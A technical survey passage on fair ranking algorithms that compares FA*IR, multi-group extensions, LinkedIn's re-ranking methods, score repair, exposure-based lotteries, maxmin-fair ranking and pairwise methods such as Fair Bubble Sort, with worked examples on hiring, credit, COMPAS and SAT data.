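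These results mostly reflect how strictly each method applies the target. Applicants under 25 make up 15% of the loan data. With a target of 15%, the block algorithm used blocks of 20 and required three applicants under 25 in each. FA\*IR requires only one in the first 20 places, even without the correction for repeated testing. The researchers rounded *p·i* up for the method of Celis and colleagues, which requires a protected candidate in first place at any target above zero. If the top-scoring person is not protected, they fall to second place or lower, and the underranking is at least 2.

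The comparison therefore does not show that FA\*IR moves people inefficiently. Among rankings that meet its minimums, FA\*IR's has the lowest possible underranking. A more informative test would raise FA\*IR's target until both methods included the same number of protected candidates, then compare how far the other candidates had fallen under each.

### Equal scores, unequal treatment

The method treats people with the same qualifications differently because of their group. Zehlike and colleagues accept that this conflicts with the principle of individual fairness, and they count any departure from that principle as a loss of utility. They record the largest loss instead of an average so that an organization can trace it to a specific person.

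Under this accounting, a candidate's loss depends only on lower-scoring candidates ranked above them, so someone who falls behind 50 people with the same score has a recorded loss of zero. Underranking would measure that fall.

The main reply to the objection is that scores are not the same as merit. A score may understate the ability of protected candidates, in which case moving them up corrects an error. Zehlike and colleagues point out that the minimum table limits the damage from such a bias, because the number of protected candidates cannot fall below the table's minimum however low their scores are. Gorantla and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own measure, underranking, which treats a candidate's original position as the deserved one. A true ranking by merit may be debatable or unavailable, for example because the data are incomplete.

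This reply's strength depends on how large the bias is relative to the loss. Placing P2 ahead of f is right on merit if the score understates P2 by more than 10 points compared with f. Placing P1 ahead of d requires an error of more than 40 points. In the SAT data, women scored about 25 points lower than men on average, and the largest loss was about 40 points. Even if bias caused the whole average gap, correcting for it would not justify the largest loss.

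The reply is also about groups, while individuals bear the losses. The non-protected candidates just above the cutoff lose interviews, though they may not have benefited from any bias in the scores. The highest-scoring protected candidates move up first, and they may not be the ones the scores treated most unfairly. Because the method preserves the order within each group, it cannot correct errors in how two members of the same group are ranked.

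Some people defend a minimum share on other grounds, such as a legal duty or the value of a mixed workforce. The scores can then be accurate, and the losses are ones the organization has chosen to accept. It can reduce them by lowering the target. At 30%, FA\*IR would leave d in fourth place, and nobody from the protected group would appear before position 6.

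## Extending the method to several groups

An employer who wants to guarantee places for both women and people with disabilities cannot rely on running FA\*IR once for each group, because moving one group up can push the other down. Methods for several groups have to account for all the minimums together, which is even harder when one person can belong to more than one group.

### What goes wrong with one table per group

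In 2022, Zehlike and colleagues illustrated the problem with a ranking of ten loan applicants. The first eight are older white applicants, the ninth is an older Black applicant and the tenth is a young white applicant. The two protected groups are older Black applicants and young white applicants, each with a target of 30%. At α = 0.1, FA\*IR requires at least one member of each group in the first seven places, but does not require any in the first six. The first six places go to older white applicants, so both minimums would have to be met at position 7, which only one person can hold.

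Running the method once for each group doesn't help. The run for young white applicants moves one of them up to position 7. It treats the older Black applicant as non-protected, so they drop from ninth to tenth. A second run moves the older Black applicant up to position 7, which pushes the young white applicant to position 8 and breaks the minimum the first run met.

The solution is to place one of the two early, in sixth place. FA\*IR doesn't look ahead like this because it handles a single group, whose minimum rises by at most one per position.

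Merging the groups into one with a target of 60% removes the conflict, but it lets one group take most of the guaranteed places. In the same example, the merged group's places at positions 3, 5 and 7 all go to older Black applicants, whose scores are higher. The first young white applicant appears at position 9.

With several protected groups, a single count of protected candidates is also not enough to describe a prefix. If there are two groups and the first four places must include two protected candidates, both could come from the first group, both from the second, or one from each.

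### A joint test for all groups

Zehlike and colleagues replace FA\*IR's coin with a weighted die that has one face for each group, including the non-protected one. The counts in the first *i* places then follow a multinomial distribution, and the test uses the probability that every protected group has at most the number of places it has in the list:

$$F(x_1, \dots, x_g; i, p) = P(X_1 \le x_1, \dots, X_g \le x_g)$$

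As before, a prefix passes if this probability is above the significance level.

Suppose two protected groups, A and B, each have a target of one third. Four rolls of the die have 81 equally likely outcomes. Five of them contain at most one A and no B, so a list with one A and no B among the first four candidates gets a probability of 5/81, or 0.062, and fails at α = 0.1. A list with two As and no B gets 11/81, or 0.136, and a list with one of each gets 21/81, or 0.259, so both pass.

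Several combinations can therefore meet the requirement at one position, so the method needs a tree instead of a table. Each level of the tree is a position, and each branch is one acceptable way to add protected candidates. The list below gives the minimums from the paper's example before any correction, leaving out combinations that another entry already covers.

| Position | Acceptable minimums |
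|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | None |
| 3 | One A, or one B |
| 4 | Two As, or two Bs, or one of each |
| 5 | Three As, or three Bs, or one of each |
| 6 | Two As and one B, or one A and two Bs |

A surplus of one group can make up for only a limited shortage of the other, because the joint probability is never higher than the probability for either group alone. A list that passes the joint test therefore also passes a separate test for each group at the same significance level. In this example, the first six places must include at least one candidate from each group.

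To build a list, the algorithm follows one path through the tree and merges the groups' queues as FA\*IR does. If several branches are acceptable, it chooses the one with the highest *F* and breaks ties at random.

Choosing the branch with the best available candidates would preserve more of the original order. Zehlike and colleagues reject this rule because it assumes that scores are comparable between groups. If scores understate Black women's ability more than white women's, for example, the rule would keep favoring white women. Their argument is weakened by the fact that the algorithm already compares scores between groups whenever no minimum is due.

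The proof that FA\*IR changes a ranking as little as possible does not extend to several groups. A protected candidate can end up below a lower-scoring member of another protected group. The published pseudocode also picks a branch without checking who is already in the list. In the example, if the first two places include an A and the algorithm randomly chooses B at position 3, it puts a B in third place even though the list had already met the requirement.

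### Correcting the joint test, and what it costs

The joint test rejects too many fair lists even at a single position. At position 6, a list fails if either group is missing or if each has exactly one member. Of the 729 possible outcomes of six rolls, 157 fail, so the test rejects 21.5% of fair lists at a nominal level of 10%. A single test for one group never exceeds its nominal level. The joint test can exceed it because *F* is the probability that both groups have counts this low or lower, while a shortage in either group is enough to fail.

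The correction therefore has to make up for this as well as for repeated testing. Zehlike and colleagues found no formula for it and use simulation:

1. Build the tree for a trial significance level.
2. Generate 10,000 fair lists by rolling the die, and count how many fail.
3. Adjust the level by binary search and repeat until the failure rate is close to α.

In the example with two groups, the corrected tree requires no protected candidate until position 6, instead of position 3.

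Each step of the search needs a new tree, and trees grow quickly. Six protected groups can share the first 100 places in about 1.7 billion combinations of counts, although the tree needs only those near the minimum. The researchers save time by merging duplicate branches, storing only half of a symmetrical tree and starting with short lists. They also estimate the level for a long list by fitting a curve to the levels for short ones. Even so, a corrected tree for 100 places and six protected groups takes several weeks to calculate.

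A finished tree can be reused, like a minimum table, and it also covers shorter lists. This suits targets set by law, which rarely change. Every new set of shares needs its own tree, so reuse does not suit a recruiting site that takes its target from the candidate pool of each search.

### Separate groups compared with a merged one

Zehlike and colleagues compared the joint method with one-group FA\*IR applied to a merged group. They measured exposure, the attention a position is assumed to receive, which falls with the logarithm of the position.

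One test again ranked criminal defendants, this time selecting the top 500. The protected groups were people aged 25 to 45 and people under 25, and the targets were their shares of the data, 57% and 22%. The original top 500 included nobody under 25. The merged version, with a target of 79%, still included nobody under 25, because defendants aged 25 to 45 had better scores and filled all the guaranteed places. The joint method gave people under 25 about 20% of the total exposure.

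This raised the largest loss of score from 0.01 in the merged version to 0.21, and the loss of NDCG from 0.001 to 0.035.

The researchers also divided the defendants into 12 groups by race, sex and age. They protected the three that ranked lowest: young men of color, young women of color and young white women. No one from these groups appeared in the original top 300. With a target of 25% for each, the joint method gave every group about 22% of the exposure. The merged version, with a target of 75%, gave young men of color 48%, young women of color 14% and young white women 5%. NDCG fell by 0.18 with the joint method and 0.15 with the merged one, so here the more even division caused only a slightly larger loss.

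Protected groups can also lose exposure. When people under 25 and people aged 25 to 45 each had a target of one third, the older group lost exposure and the younger group gained it. The person aged 25 to 45 with the largest loss of score fell 116 places.

With only one protected group, the two methods should give the same result, but they differed slightly in a list of 1,500 because the simulated correction is less precise. The researchers recommend the original version for a single protected group.

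### LinkedIn's four algorithms

Geyik and colleagues apply the plain rule described earlier to groups whose shares add up to 100%. Each group's minimum is *p·i* rounded down, and its cap is *p·i* rounded up, so the two differ by at most one place in any prefix. A group that would get more than its share on scores alone must therefore give up places, which never happens to the protected group under FA\*IR.

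The rule effectively sets a series of deadlines for each group. A group with a 30% share, for example, must have at least one member in the top 4 positions, two in the top 7 and three in the top 10. The four algorithms differ in how they take upcoming deadlines into account.

DetGreedy plans ahead the least. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, the algorithm takes the highest-scoring remaining candidate from that group. Otherwise it takes the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group below its cap.

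In the paper's example, groups A, B and C have target shares of 55%, 30% and 15%. The first nine places hold five As, three Bs and one C. The situation at position 10 is as follows:

| Group | Already placed | Minimum at position 10 | Cap at position 10 | Next member due by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (55%) | 5 | 5 | 6 | Position 11 |
| B (30%) | 3 | 3 | 3 | Position 14 |
| C (15%) | 1 | 1 | 2 | Position 14 |

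All three minimums are already met, and B has reached its cap. DetGreedy takes the next candidate from A or C, whichever has the higher score. DetCons, the conservative version, takes the next candidate from the group with the earliest deadline, which is A.

DetCons calculates the deadlines without rounding, here 10.9 for A and 13.3 for C. DetRelaxed rounds them up to whole positions and, when groups have the same deadline, picks the candidate with the highest score. Both methods choose A in this example, but they can differ when deadlines are close. With shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, the unrounded deadlines for the first member of each group are 2.5, 2.9 and 4. DetCons always gives first place to the largest group. DetRelaxed rounds the first two deadlines up to 3, so it gives first place to the highest-scoring candidate from those two groups.

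DetConstSort adds a candidate only when a group's minimum rises, then moves that candidate up past lower-scoring ones as long as none of them misses a deadline. With shares of 55%, 30% and 15%, the first C is due by position 7 and enters the list in fifth place, behind three As and one B. If this C has the highest score, each of the other four can drop one place and still meet their deadline, so C moves up to first place. DetCons would have put an A first regardless of the scores.

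### Which of them can fail

An algorithm fails if it reaches a position where two groups are due at once. Geyik and colleagues prove that DetGreedy, DetCons and DetRelaxed never fail with up to three groups, provided each group has enough candidates.

Two groups cannot both be due a place at the next position. The places they lack between them, compared with their exact shares, are places the third group has in excess, and the cap keeps that excess below one. The next position adds at most one place to their combined share, so together they are owed less than two.

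With four groups, two can be ahead of their minimum shares at the same time. Suppose the shares are 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, and the best candidates from the two small groups have the highest scores. DetGreedy gives them the first two places. At position 3, 40% of three is 1.2, so each large group must have at least one member, but only one place is left. The paper uses a similar example to show that DetGreedy can fail with four or more groups.

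DetConstSort can always meet every group's minimum, however many groups there are. The groups' shares add up to 100%, so their minimums at position *i*, rounded down, add up to at most *i*, and the first *i* positions have room for all the required candidates.

The paper leaves open whether DetCons and DetRelaxed can fail with four or more groups. A standard argument about deadlines shows that they cannot. Suppose a group missed a deadline at position *d*. Let *t* be the last position before that where the algorithm placed someone who was not yet due by *d*, or zero if there is none. Since the algorithm always takes the earliest deadline, the caps must have blocked everyone who was due by *d* and still waiting, so these people became eligible only after *t*. In a group with share *p*, at most *p*(*d* − *t*) people can become eligible after *t* and be due by *d*. Across all groups, that is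 at most *d* − *t* people, which is the number of places available. Every one of those places went to such a person, so nobody can have missed the deadline.

### What the simulations found

Geyik and colleagues tested the algorithms on artificial rankings with two to ten groups. For each number of groups, they drew 100,000 random sets of target shares and combined each set with ten random pools of candidates, which made a million ranking tasks. Every pool had 100 candidates per group with random scores between 0 and 1, and every ranked list had 100 places.

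DetGreedy missed minimums more often as the number of groups grew, while DetCons, DetRelaxed and DetConstSort never missed one. But DetGreedy had clearly the highest NDCG, because it picks the highest-scoring candidate whenever the bounds allow. DetConstSort had the next highest NDCG, slightly ahead of DetCons and DetRelaxed, but those two stayed slightly closer to the target shares throughout the list.

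The choice therefore depends on the number of groups. With two or three groups, DetGreedy gives the best quality and always meets the minimums. LinkedIn chose it for its live test with gender. With four or more, an organization that has promised strict minimums needs one of the other three algorithms, of which DetConstSort loses the least quality.

The loss of quality is probably larger in practice than in the simulation, where all groups' scores came from the same distribution and candidates from different groups were therefore usually about equally good. When one group's scores are much lower, as in the data on defendants, meeting its minimum lowers quality more.

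### When a greedy method is enough

Celis and colleagues showed which versions of the problem have a fast exact solution. If there are only caps and each candidate belongs to one group, a greedy method is optimal. It fills each position with the best remaining candidate whose group is below its cap.

To see why, suppose the best list first differs from the greedy one at position *k*. The greedy choice for that position appears further down the best list or not at all. If it appears further down, swapping it into position *k* breaks no cap, because nobody else from its group is in between. The swap also puts a better candidate higher, so this list was not the best. If the greedy choice is missing, putting it in position *k* improves this list in the same way.

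With two groups, a cap on one is the same as a minimum for the other, but with more groups, caps alone give weaker guarantees. In the example with shares of 55%, 30% and 15%, the caps at position 10 are 6 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C. If A and C both reach their caps, only two places are left for B, but its minimum under LinkedIn's rule is three.

Adding minimums makes the problem harder but still solvable. Celis and colleagues turn it into a minimum-cost flow problem, the problem of finding the cheapest way to send goods through a network. Each unit of flow represents one candidate and travels through their group's part of the network. The point where it leaves determines the candidate's position. The network's capacities enforce the caps, and a large bonus on certain links makes the flow meet the minimums.

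The flow method finds the best list for any number of separate groups, including cases where DetGreedy fails, but it is much slower. For 100 places, three groups and 10,000 candidates, it takes on the order of a billion steps, compared with 10,000 for the greedy method. Celis and colleagues left open whether a much faster exact method exists for caps and minimums together.

### People who belong to several groups

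A Black woman counts toward both the minimum for women and the minimum for Black candidates. Celis and colleagues prove that if each person can belong to three or more groups, it is NP-hard even to decide whether any list respects all the caps. They do not settle the case of two groups per person.

The difficulty is clear when every group has a cap of one. The task is then to find enough people such that no two share a group, and choosing one person can rule out many others.

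Approximate methods offer limited help. When the only constraints are caps, Celis and colleagues give a fast algorithm that works if there are always enough suitable candidates. If each person belongs to at most three groups, the algorithm guarantees at least a fifth of the best possible value, but it may include up to twice as many people from a group as the cap allows, so a cap of half the places or more may have no effect.

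These results apply when the number of groups can grow without limit. For a small, fixed number of groups, an exact method exists, but its running time grows roughly as *n*^*q* for *n* places and *q* combinations of attributes. With 100 places, four combinations require about 10⁸ steps and twelve require about 10²⁴, which is far too many to run in practice.

### Treating each combination as its own group

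Zehlike et al. and Geyik et al. both suggest treating each combination of attributes as a separate group. Everyone then belongs to exactly one group, so the simpler algorithms work again.

Separate minimums for women and Black candidates can miss people who belong to both groups. A list of five white women and five Black men is half female and half Black, yet includes no Black women. Setting a minimum for Black women as well prevents this.

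However, combining attributes multiplies the number of groups. Two sexes, two racial categories and three age bands make 12 groups. LinkedIn's algorithms can easily handle that many, but the joint test already takes weeks with six.

A small group's first guaranteed place also comes far down the ranking. Young white women made up 1.2% of the defendants in the earlier example. If that share is the target, their first guaranteed place is at position 84 with rounding down, and at position 191 with a binomial test for this group alone at α = 0.1 without a correction. For young women of color, at 2.8%, the first guaranteed place is at position 36 with rounding down and position 82 with the test.

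Guarantees for the broader groups also get weaker. Suppose the 12 groups are equally large. Up to position 11, LinkedIn's rule sets a minimum of zero and a maximum of one for each group, so the first six places can go to one man from each of the six male groups. A rule for sex alone would require three women among those six.

An organization could keep the minimums for women and for Black candidates and add one for Black women. The groups then overlap again, which brings back the harder problem. *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (Cai, 2026) studies this arrangement for a single cutoff, such as the top 500 applicants to a college, where the group limits apply to the whole selected set and not to every prefix.

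Ties are the main obstacle. If many applicants have the same score at the cutoff, the choice among them affects the group totals. Cai proves that with many groups, even checking whether some choice satisfies all the limits is NP-hard. When the number of groups grows only slowly with the size of the pool, there is still probably no method much faster than trying every possible selection.

With a small, fixed number of groups and a short list, the check takes time proportional to the number of applicants. Tied applicants who belong to exactly the same groups are interchangeable, so only the number chosen from each combination of groups matters. Three overlapping groups allow eight combinations, however many applicants there are.

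Exact solvers are another option for small problems. *An optimization-based approach to ranking aggregation with weak order outputs* (Aledo, Domínguez and colleagues, 2025) uses integer programming to combine several rankings into one that may contain ties. The model can set a minimum and a maximum share for each group in the upper part of the list. It checks these shares only after each complete set of tied candidates, so it does not constrain the order within a tie.

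## How it compares with other ways of re-ranking

FA\*IR guarantees a minimum number of protected candidates in every prefix. Other methods control the groups' scores, the attention they receive, the losses of individuals, or how often a member of one group ranks above a member of another. A list can meet one of these conditions and break another, so choosing a method mostly means choosing what to guarantee.

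### Repairing the scores

Score repair changes the scores and then sorts the candidates as usual. Feldman and colleagues proposed it in *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015), and Zehlike and colleagues compared FA\*IR with a version that uses quantile matching. This version gives each protected candidate the score of the non-protected candidate who ranks at the same percentile of their own group. If women are the protected group, the median woman gets the median man's score, and the woman at the 90th percentile of women gets the score of the man at the 90th percentile of men.

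Among the eight college applicants in the first example, the men scored 14, 12, 10 and 6, and the women scored 11, 8, 7 and 4. Repair raises the women's scores to match the men's. If men come first in ties, the new order is B D C F E K L O, with one woman in the first two places and two in the first four. FA\*IR with a target of 50% would leave the original order unchanged.

Repair gives a group roughly the same share of every part of the list as it has of the pool. It doesn't allow for chance variation, and a protected group that already does better than its share loses places.

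Zehlike and colleagues ran both methods on the three XING searches and on the defendants (from a pool of 18,000), loan applicants (from 1,000) and SAT test takers (from 1.6 million) from their earlier tests. The defendants' scores come from COMPAS, a 137-question assessment that some US courts use to predict reoffending.

For XING, they replaced the site's order with their own score, which multiplied months of work experience and education by the number of profile views. Each target was a multiple of 10% close to the group's share of the data. In the last four columns, the first figure is for FA\*IR and the second for repair. "Places fallen" is the drop in rank of the candidate with the largest loss of score.

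| Ranking and protected group | Target | Share before | Share after | NDCG | Largest loss | Places fallen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, Black defendants | 50% | 25% | 46% / 51% | 0.986 / 0.978 | 0.203 / 0.228 | 319 / 393 |
| COMPAS, men | 80% | 73% | 77% / 81% | 1.000 / 0.997 | 0.119 / 0.209 | 161 / 294 |
| COMPAS, women | 20% | 28% | 28% / 19% | 1.000 / 0.997 | 0.224 / 0.303 | 1 / 278 |
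| Credit, women | 70% | 74% | 74% / 69% | 1.000 / 0.999 | 0 / 0.120 | 0 / 8 |
| Credit, under 25 | 20% | 9% | 15% / 15% | 0.998 / 0.995 | 0.044 / 0.166 | 7 / 8 |
| Credit, under 35 | 60% | 24% | 50% / 55% | 0.991 / 0.985 | 0.114 / 0.212 | 30 / 36 |
| SAT, women | 60% | 49% | 57% / 56% | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.017 / 0.017 | 365 / 241 |
| XING economist, women | 30% | 28% | 28% / 28% | 1.000 / 0.994 | 0 / 0.611 | 0 / 5 |
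| XING analyst, men | 40% | 43% | 43% / 43% | 1.000 / 0.942 | 0 / 1.000 | 0 / 5 |
| XING copywriter, women | 30% | 30% | 30% / 30% | 1.000 / 0.978 | 0 / 0.447 | 0 / 10 |

FA\*IR usually reduces ranking quality less than other re-ranking methods, but often because it changes the ranking less. In the COMPAS test by race, its NDCG was 0.9858, against 0.9779 for repair, and the defendant who dropped furthest fell 319 places instead of 393. It also placed fewer Black defendants in the top 1,000 than repair did.

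The test with loan applicants under 25 is a closer comparison. Both methods selected the same 100 people, so the difference in their largest losses, 0.044 with FA\*IR and 0.166 with repair, comes entirely from the order. Repair spreads the young applicants through the whole list, while FA\*IR moves them up only as far as the minimum requires. This smaller gain for the young applicants is why the older ones lose less under FA\*IR.

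In two tests, repair reduced the protected group's share of the top ranks. Women made up 28% of the top 1,000 defendants before re-ranking and 19% after repair. FA\*IR kept their share at 28%.

FA\*IR did worse than repair on the SAT data. The worst-treated candidate fell 365 places under FA\*IR and 241 under repair. The best test taker FA\*IR left out had scored about 20 points more than someone it included, compared with about 10 points under repair. This is probably because FA\*IR's target for women was 60%, above their 53% share of all test takers, while repair aims only for their share of the pool.

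FA\*IR also makes the target share easier to control. Repair has a "partial" setting that mixes original and repaired scores, but the user cannot set a particular share directly. With FA\*IR, Zehlike and colleagues raised the share of young loan applicants to 30%, twice their share of the data, with almost no change in NDCG.

### Allocating attention

A list can pass FA\*IR's test at every prefix and still give the protected group much less attention. In the earlier example, FA\*IR produced the list a b c P1 d e P2 f P3 g for a target of 50%. Suppose position *i* receives exposure of 1/log₂(*i* + 1). The protected candidates at positions 4, 7 and 9 then average 0.355, and the other seven average 0.497. The averages in the original order were 0.315 and 0.514, so re-ranking narrowed the gap. Placing the protected candidates at positions 2, 4 and 9 would close it, with both groups averaging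 0.454.

A list can also fail FA\*IR's test even though protected candidates get more exposure on average than everyone else. With protected candidates at positions 1, 9 and 10, their average exposure is 0.530, compared with 0.422 for the others. The list still fails at position 7, because only one of the first seven candidates is protected.

Singh and Joachims (2018) control exposure directly in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*. Their example has six job applicants. The men's probabilities of being relevant to an employer are 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79, and the women's are 0.78, 0.77 and 0.76. Sorting by relevance puts all three men first, so their average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39. The women get 45% less exposure (the paper gives 30%), although their average relevance is only 0.03 lower. FA\*IR would accept this list at a target of 50% women, because the fourth place goes to a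 woman.

No single order of these six people gives both groups the equal average of 0.55. If a woman comes first, the women's average is at least 0.58, and if a man does, it is at most 0.52. Singh and Joachims therefore use a lottery over several lists, which they construct in three steps:

1. They set up a table of unknown probabilities, in which $P_{ij}$ is the chance that candidate *i* gets position *j*. Every row and every column must add up to 1. With $u_i$ as a candidate's relevance and $v_j$ as the exposure of a position, the goal is to maximize
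$$\sum_i \sum_j u_i P_{ij} v_j$$
2. They add the fairness condition that both groups, $G_0$ and $G_1$, have the same average exposure:
$$\frac{1}{|G_0|}\sum_{i \in G_0}\sum_j P_{ij}v_j = \frac{1}{|G_1|}\sum_{i \in G_1}\sum_j P_{ij}v_j$$
The goal and the conditions are all linear, so standard software for linear programs finds the best table.
3. They convert the table into actual lists. A result called the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that any such table is a weighted mix of ordinary rankings. If two people each have a 50% chance of either position, the mix is a coin toss between the two possible orders. For *N* candidates, at most (*N* − 1)² + 1 rankings are necessary. The system then draws one of them at random, using the weights as probabilities.

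For the six applicants, a mix of two rankings is enough. The expected discounted cumulative gain (NDCG before scaling to a maximum of 1) falls by 0.4%, from 3.8193 to 3.8031.

Equal exposure can reduce the quality of the ranking much more when the groups differ in relevance. If the women's probabilities of being relevant were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the same lottery would still be the solution, and about every second place would go to someone of little relevance. Singh and Joachims also propose a condition that makes each group's exposure proportional to its average relevance. In the original example, this gives the men an average exposure of 0.56 and the women 0.54. A further version makes expected clicks proportional to average relevance.

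The lottery is fair only on average, because every possible order of the six applicants favors one group. Singh and Joachims also suggest tying the draw to the user's identity, so that a recruiter who repeats a search gets the same list. The imbalance then averages out across recruiters, but not across one recruiter's repeated searches. This approach suits a job site that handles thousands of similar searches better than it suits an employer with a single shortlist.

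The result also depends on how much attention each position is assumed to get. Sapiezynski and colleagues object that the logarithmic curve falls too slowly. In a list of 100, it gives the last eight places together more attention than first place. A steep curve can also give odd results. If each position gets half the attention of the one above, first place alone receives about half of the total. A list with five people from each group can then count as fair even if one group's best member comes first and the other group fills the next five places.

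A linear program for 1,000 candidates has a million unknown probabilities, so it takes far more computation than FA\*IR's re-ranking. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) adapts the program to shortlists, which reduces the unknowns to 20,000 for 20 places. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) uses the same steps for candidates whose merit is uncertain and notes that solving the program makes the calculation much slower.

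### Sharing the loss by lottery

FA\*IR concentrates the loss on the non-protected candidates just above the people it moves up. García-Soriano and Bonchi (2021), in *Maxmin-Fair Ranking*, keep the minimum at every prefix but spread the loss with a lottery. They follow the philosopher John Rawls's idea that inequalities should benefit the worst-off. Their method maximizes the expected result of the worst-off person, then that of the next worst-off, and so on.

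Their example has four men and four women, in the order M1 M2 W1 M3 M4 W2 W3 W4. From the third place on, each sex must hold at least half of every prefix, rounded down. The closest list that meets this rule is M1 M2 W1 W2 M3 W3 M4 W4, in which M3 falls one place and M4 falls two. In any single list that follows the rule, someone falls at least two places. The lottery has four possible results:

| Probability | List |
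|---|---|
| 1/4 | M1 M3 W1 W3 M2 W2 M4 W4 |
| 1/2 | M2 M1 W1 W2 M3 W4 M4 W3 |
| 1/16 | M2 M1 W1 W3 M4 W2 M3 W4 |
| 3/16 | M4 M1 W1 W3 M2 W2 M3 W4 |

Every man now loses 0.75 places on average. The first four, first five and first six places of the original list each contain one woman too few, so the men must lose three places in total, which the lottery divides equally among the four men. The paper prints the last two people of the second list in the opposite order, but in that order M4 would lose 1.25 places on average.

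Unlike the exposure lottery, this lottery draws only lists that meet the minimums. However, it preserves the order within each group only on average, not in every list. M4 has a 3/16 chance of coming first, while M1, who has the highest score, has only a 1/4 chance.

There are too many valid lists to examine individually, so the algorithm builds the lottery step by step. It gives more weight to the people who do worst in the current lottery, finds the best valid list under those weights, and adds that list to the lottery. With two groups, the greedy method of Celis and colleagues finds this list quickly if it takes people in order of weight instead of score. Linear programs then determine the probabilities.

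García-Soriano and Bonchi compared the lottery with the best single list, which they built with the same kind of greedy merging that FA\*IR uses. One dataset combined the 1,000 highest-scoring men and the 1,000 highest-scoring women in the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, and only four of the top 100 were women. The other contained the 1,000 US public law school applicants with the highest admission test scores, of whom 362 were women. The table shows how many places the worst-off person lost.

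| Minimum share of women | Engineering, lottery (average) | Engineering, single list | Law, lottery (average) | Law, single list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | 44 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 20% | 96 | 180 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 30% | 186 | 358 | 5.5 | 10 |

At the higher targets, the lottery cut the worst loss by almost half. Ranking quality, measured by discounted cumulative gain, fell by at most 0.9%. The longest calculation took just under an hour.

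The lottery figures are averages, so an unlucky applicant can still fall much further in the actual draw. The case for the method depends on whether people accept a fair chance as fair treatment. García-Soriano and Bonchi suggest publishing all the lists and their probabilities before a public draw, so that applicants can check their own chances. That could work for university admissions, but it would be harder to explain in an ordinary recruiter search.

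### Comparing pairs of people

Pairwise methods measure how often a member of one group ranks above a member of another. The ten candidates in the earlier example form 21 pairs of one protected and one non-protected candidate. The protected candidate ranked higher in two of these pairs originally and in seven after FA\*IR's re-ranking. Pairwise parity would require ten or eleven.

Pairwise parity is a stricter requirement here, but it does not protect the top of the list. Suppose ten protected candidates fill the middle of a list of 20, with five non-protected candidates above them and five below. Each protected candidate ranks above half of the non-protected candidates, so the list has perfect pairwise parity. But the list fails FA\*IR's uncorrected test at position 4 if the target is 50%.

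The main advantage of comparing pairs is that it works without groups. To protect younger people, FA\*IR needs a cutoff such as 25, which separates applicants aged 24 and 26 but treats those aged 26 and 60 alike. Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Bubble Sort*, use age itself. They count the pairs in which the younger person ranks higher and the pairs in which the older person does. For *n* people of different ages, their fairness score is

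$$\varphi = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{younger higher}} - N_{\text{older higher}}|}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The score is 1 when the two counts are equal and 0 when the list runs strictly by age in either direction.

Fair Bubble Sort starts from the score-based ranking and swaps neighbors until φ reaches the level the user chose. Each swap must reverse a pair of the more common kind. Suppose four people aged 25, 35, 45 and 55 appear in that order. The younger person ranks higher in all six pairs, so φ is 0. Swapping two neighbors reverses only that pair, so each swap reduces the difference between the counts by two. After three swaps, there are three pairs of each kind and φ is 1.

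This also explains why the method makes the smallest possible change in Kendall tau distance. Reversing a pair changes the difference by at most two, so reaching φ = 1 requires reversing at least three pairs. The algorithm reverses exactly three because it can always find a suitable swap. As long as pairs with the younger person higher are more common, some younger person must be directly above an older one, since otherwise the list would run from oldest to youngest.

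Unlike with FA\*IR, the closest list is not always unique. The orders (55, 25, 35, 45) and (25, 55, 45, 35) both reverse three pairs, but the first moves the oldest person to the top and the second leaves the youngest there.

Ferrara and colleagues compared Fair Bubble Sort with FA\*IR and LinkedIn's DetConstSort on four datasets. They measured how far each method moved from the original ranking, using a version of Kendall tau distance that weights each reversed pair by the gap in scores. On all four datasets, Fair Bubble Sort reached the same φ with a smaller distance than the other two methods. Its optimality proof doesn't cover this weighted distance, but in nearly 700,000 small test cases its distance was never more than 1.46 times the minimum.

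The comparison favors Fair Bubble Sort because it was built to improve φ. The researchers acknowledge that FA\*IR, which sets a minimum for one group, does not aim for the two-sided balance that φ measures. To run FA\*IR, they had to split people into two groups at the median. They also applied it with a list length of 400, although the largest dataset has 18,692 people and φ counts every pair. The datasets are also not typical of hiring. One ranks communities by violent crime and balances them by poverty rate, and another ranks law students by test score and balances them by college grades.

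Fair Bubble Sort also did worse at the top of some lists. For the first ten places in the COMPAS data, its NDCG was 0.889, compared with 1.000 for DetConstSort at the same φ. A variant that penalizes swaps near the top more heavily raised this to 1.000 while keeping φ almost perfect. An NDCG that high means the scores in the first ten places hardly changed, so most of the rebalancing must have happened further down or between people with equal scores. A recruiter who reads only the first page might notice no difference. Ferrara and colleagues warn that φ does not guarantee a proportional share of the top places or equal exposure.

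### Building fairness into training

Training-time methods train the model itself to produce fair rankings. DELTR, by Zehlike and Castillo, adds a penalty to the training objective when the protected group receives less exposure than the other group. *End-to-end Learning for Fair Ranking Systems* (2021) instead builds the exposure linear program into the model, which outputs a table of probabilities for sampling rankings.

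*Scoring Is Not Enough* (Singh, Kash and Ohannessian, 2026) proves that a model that only assigns scores cannot always produce a fair ranking. Such a model scores each person separately, but fairness depends on who else is in the list. Suppose all candidates are equally relevant and belong to two groups. If the score depends only on relevance and group, the model puts one whole group above the other in every search, whereas a fair list would mix them. Adding random noise to the scores does not solve the problem in general, because the noise does not depend on the mix of people in a particular search.

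Singh and colleagues tested two re-ranking methods as alternatives. Like FA\*IR, both keep a queue for each group and fill the list from the top. At each place, their greedy method tries the best remaining candidate from each group and chooses the one that gives the best combination of quality and fairness so far. The user sets the weight of each goal. The second method, beam search, keeps several partly filled lists at once instead of one.

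For artificial lists of eight items, the researchers could check all 40,320 possible orders. The greedy method beat the learned scores and came close to the best possible result when quality had more than half the weight. It did worse when fairness had more weight, because an early choice could rule out a better balance later. Beam search with four lists came closer to the optimum.

Both methods also did better than the learned scores on COMPAS data, but that comparison was less evenly matched. The re-ranking methods used relevance estimates from a flexible model, while the learned scores came from a linear one, so part of the gap may be due to the weaker model.

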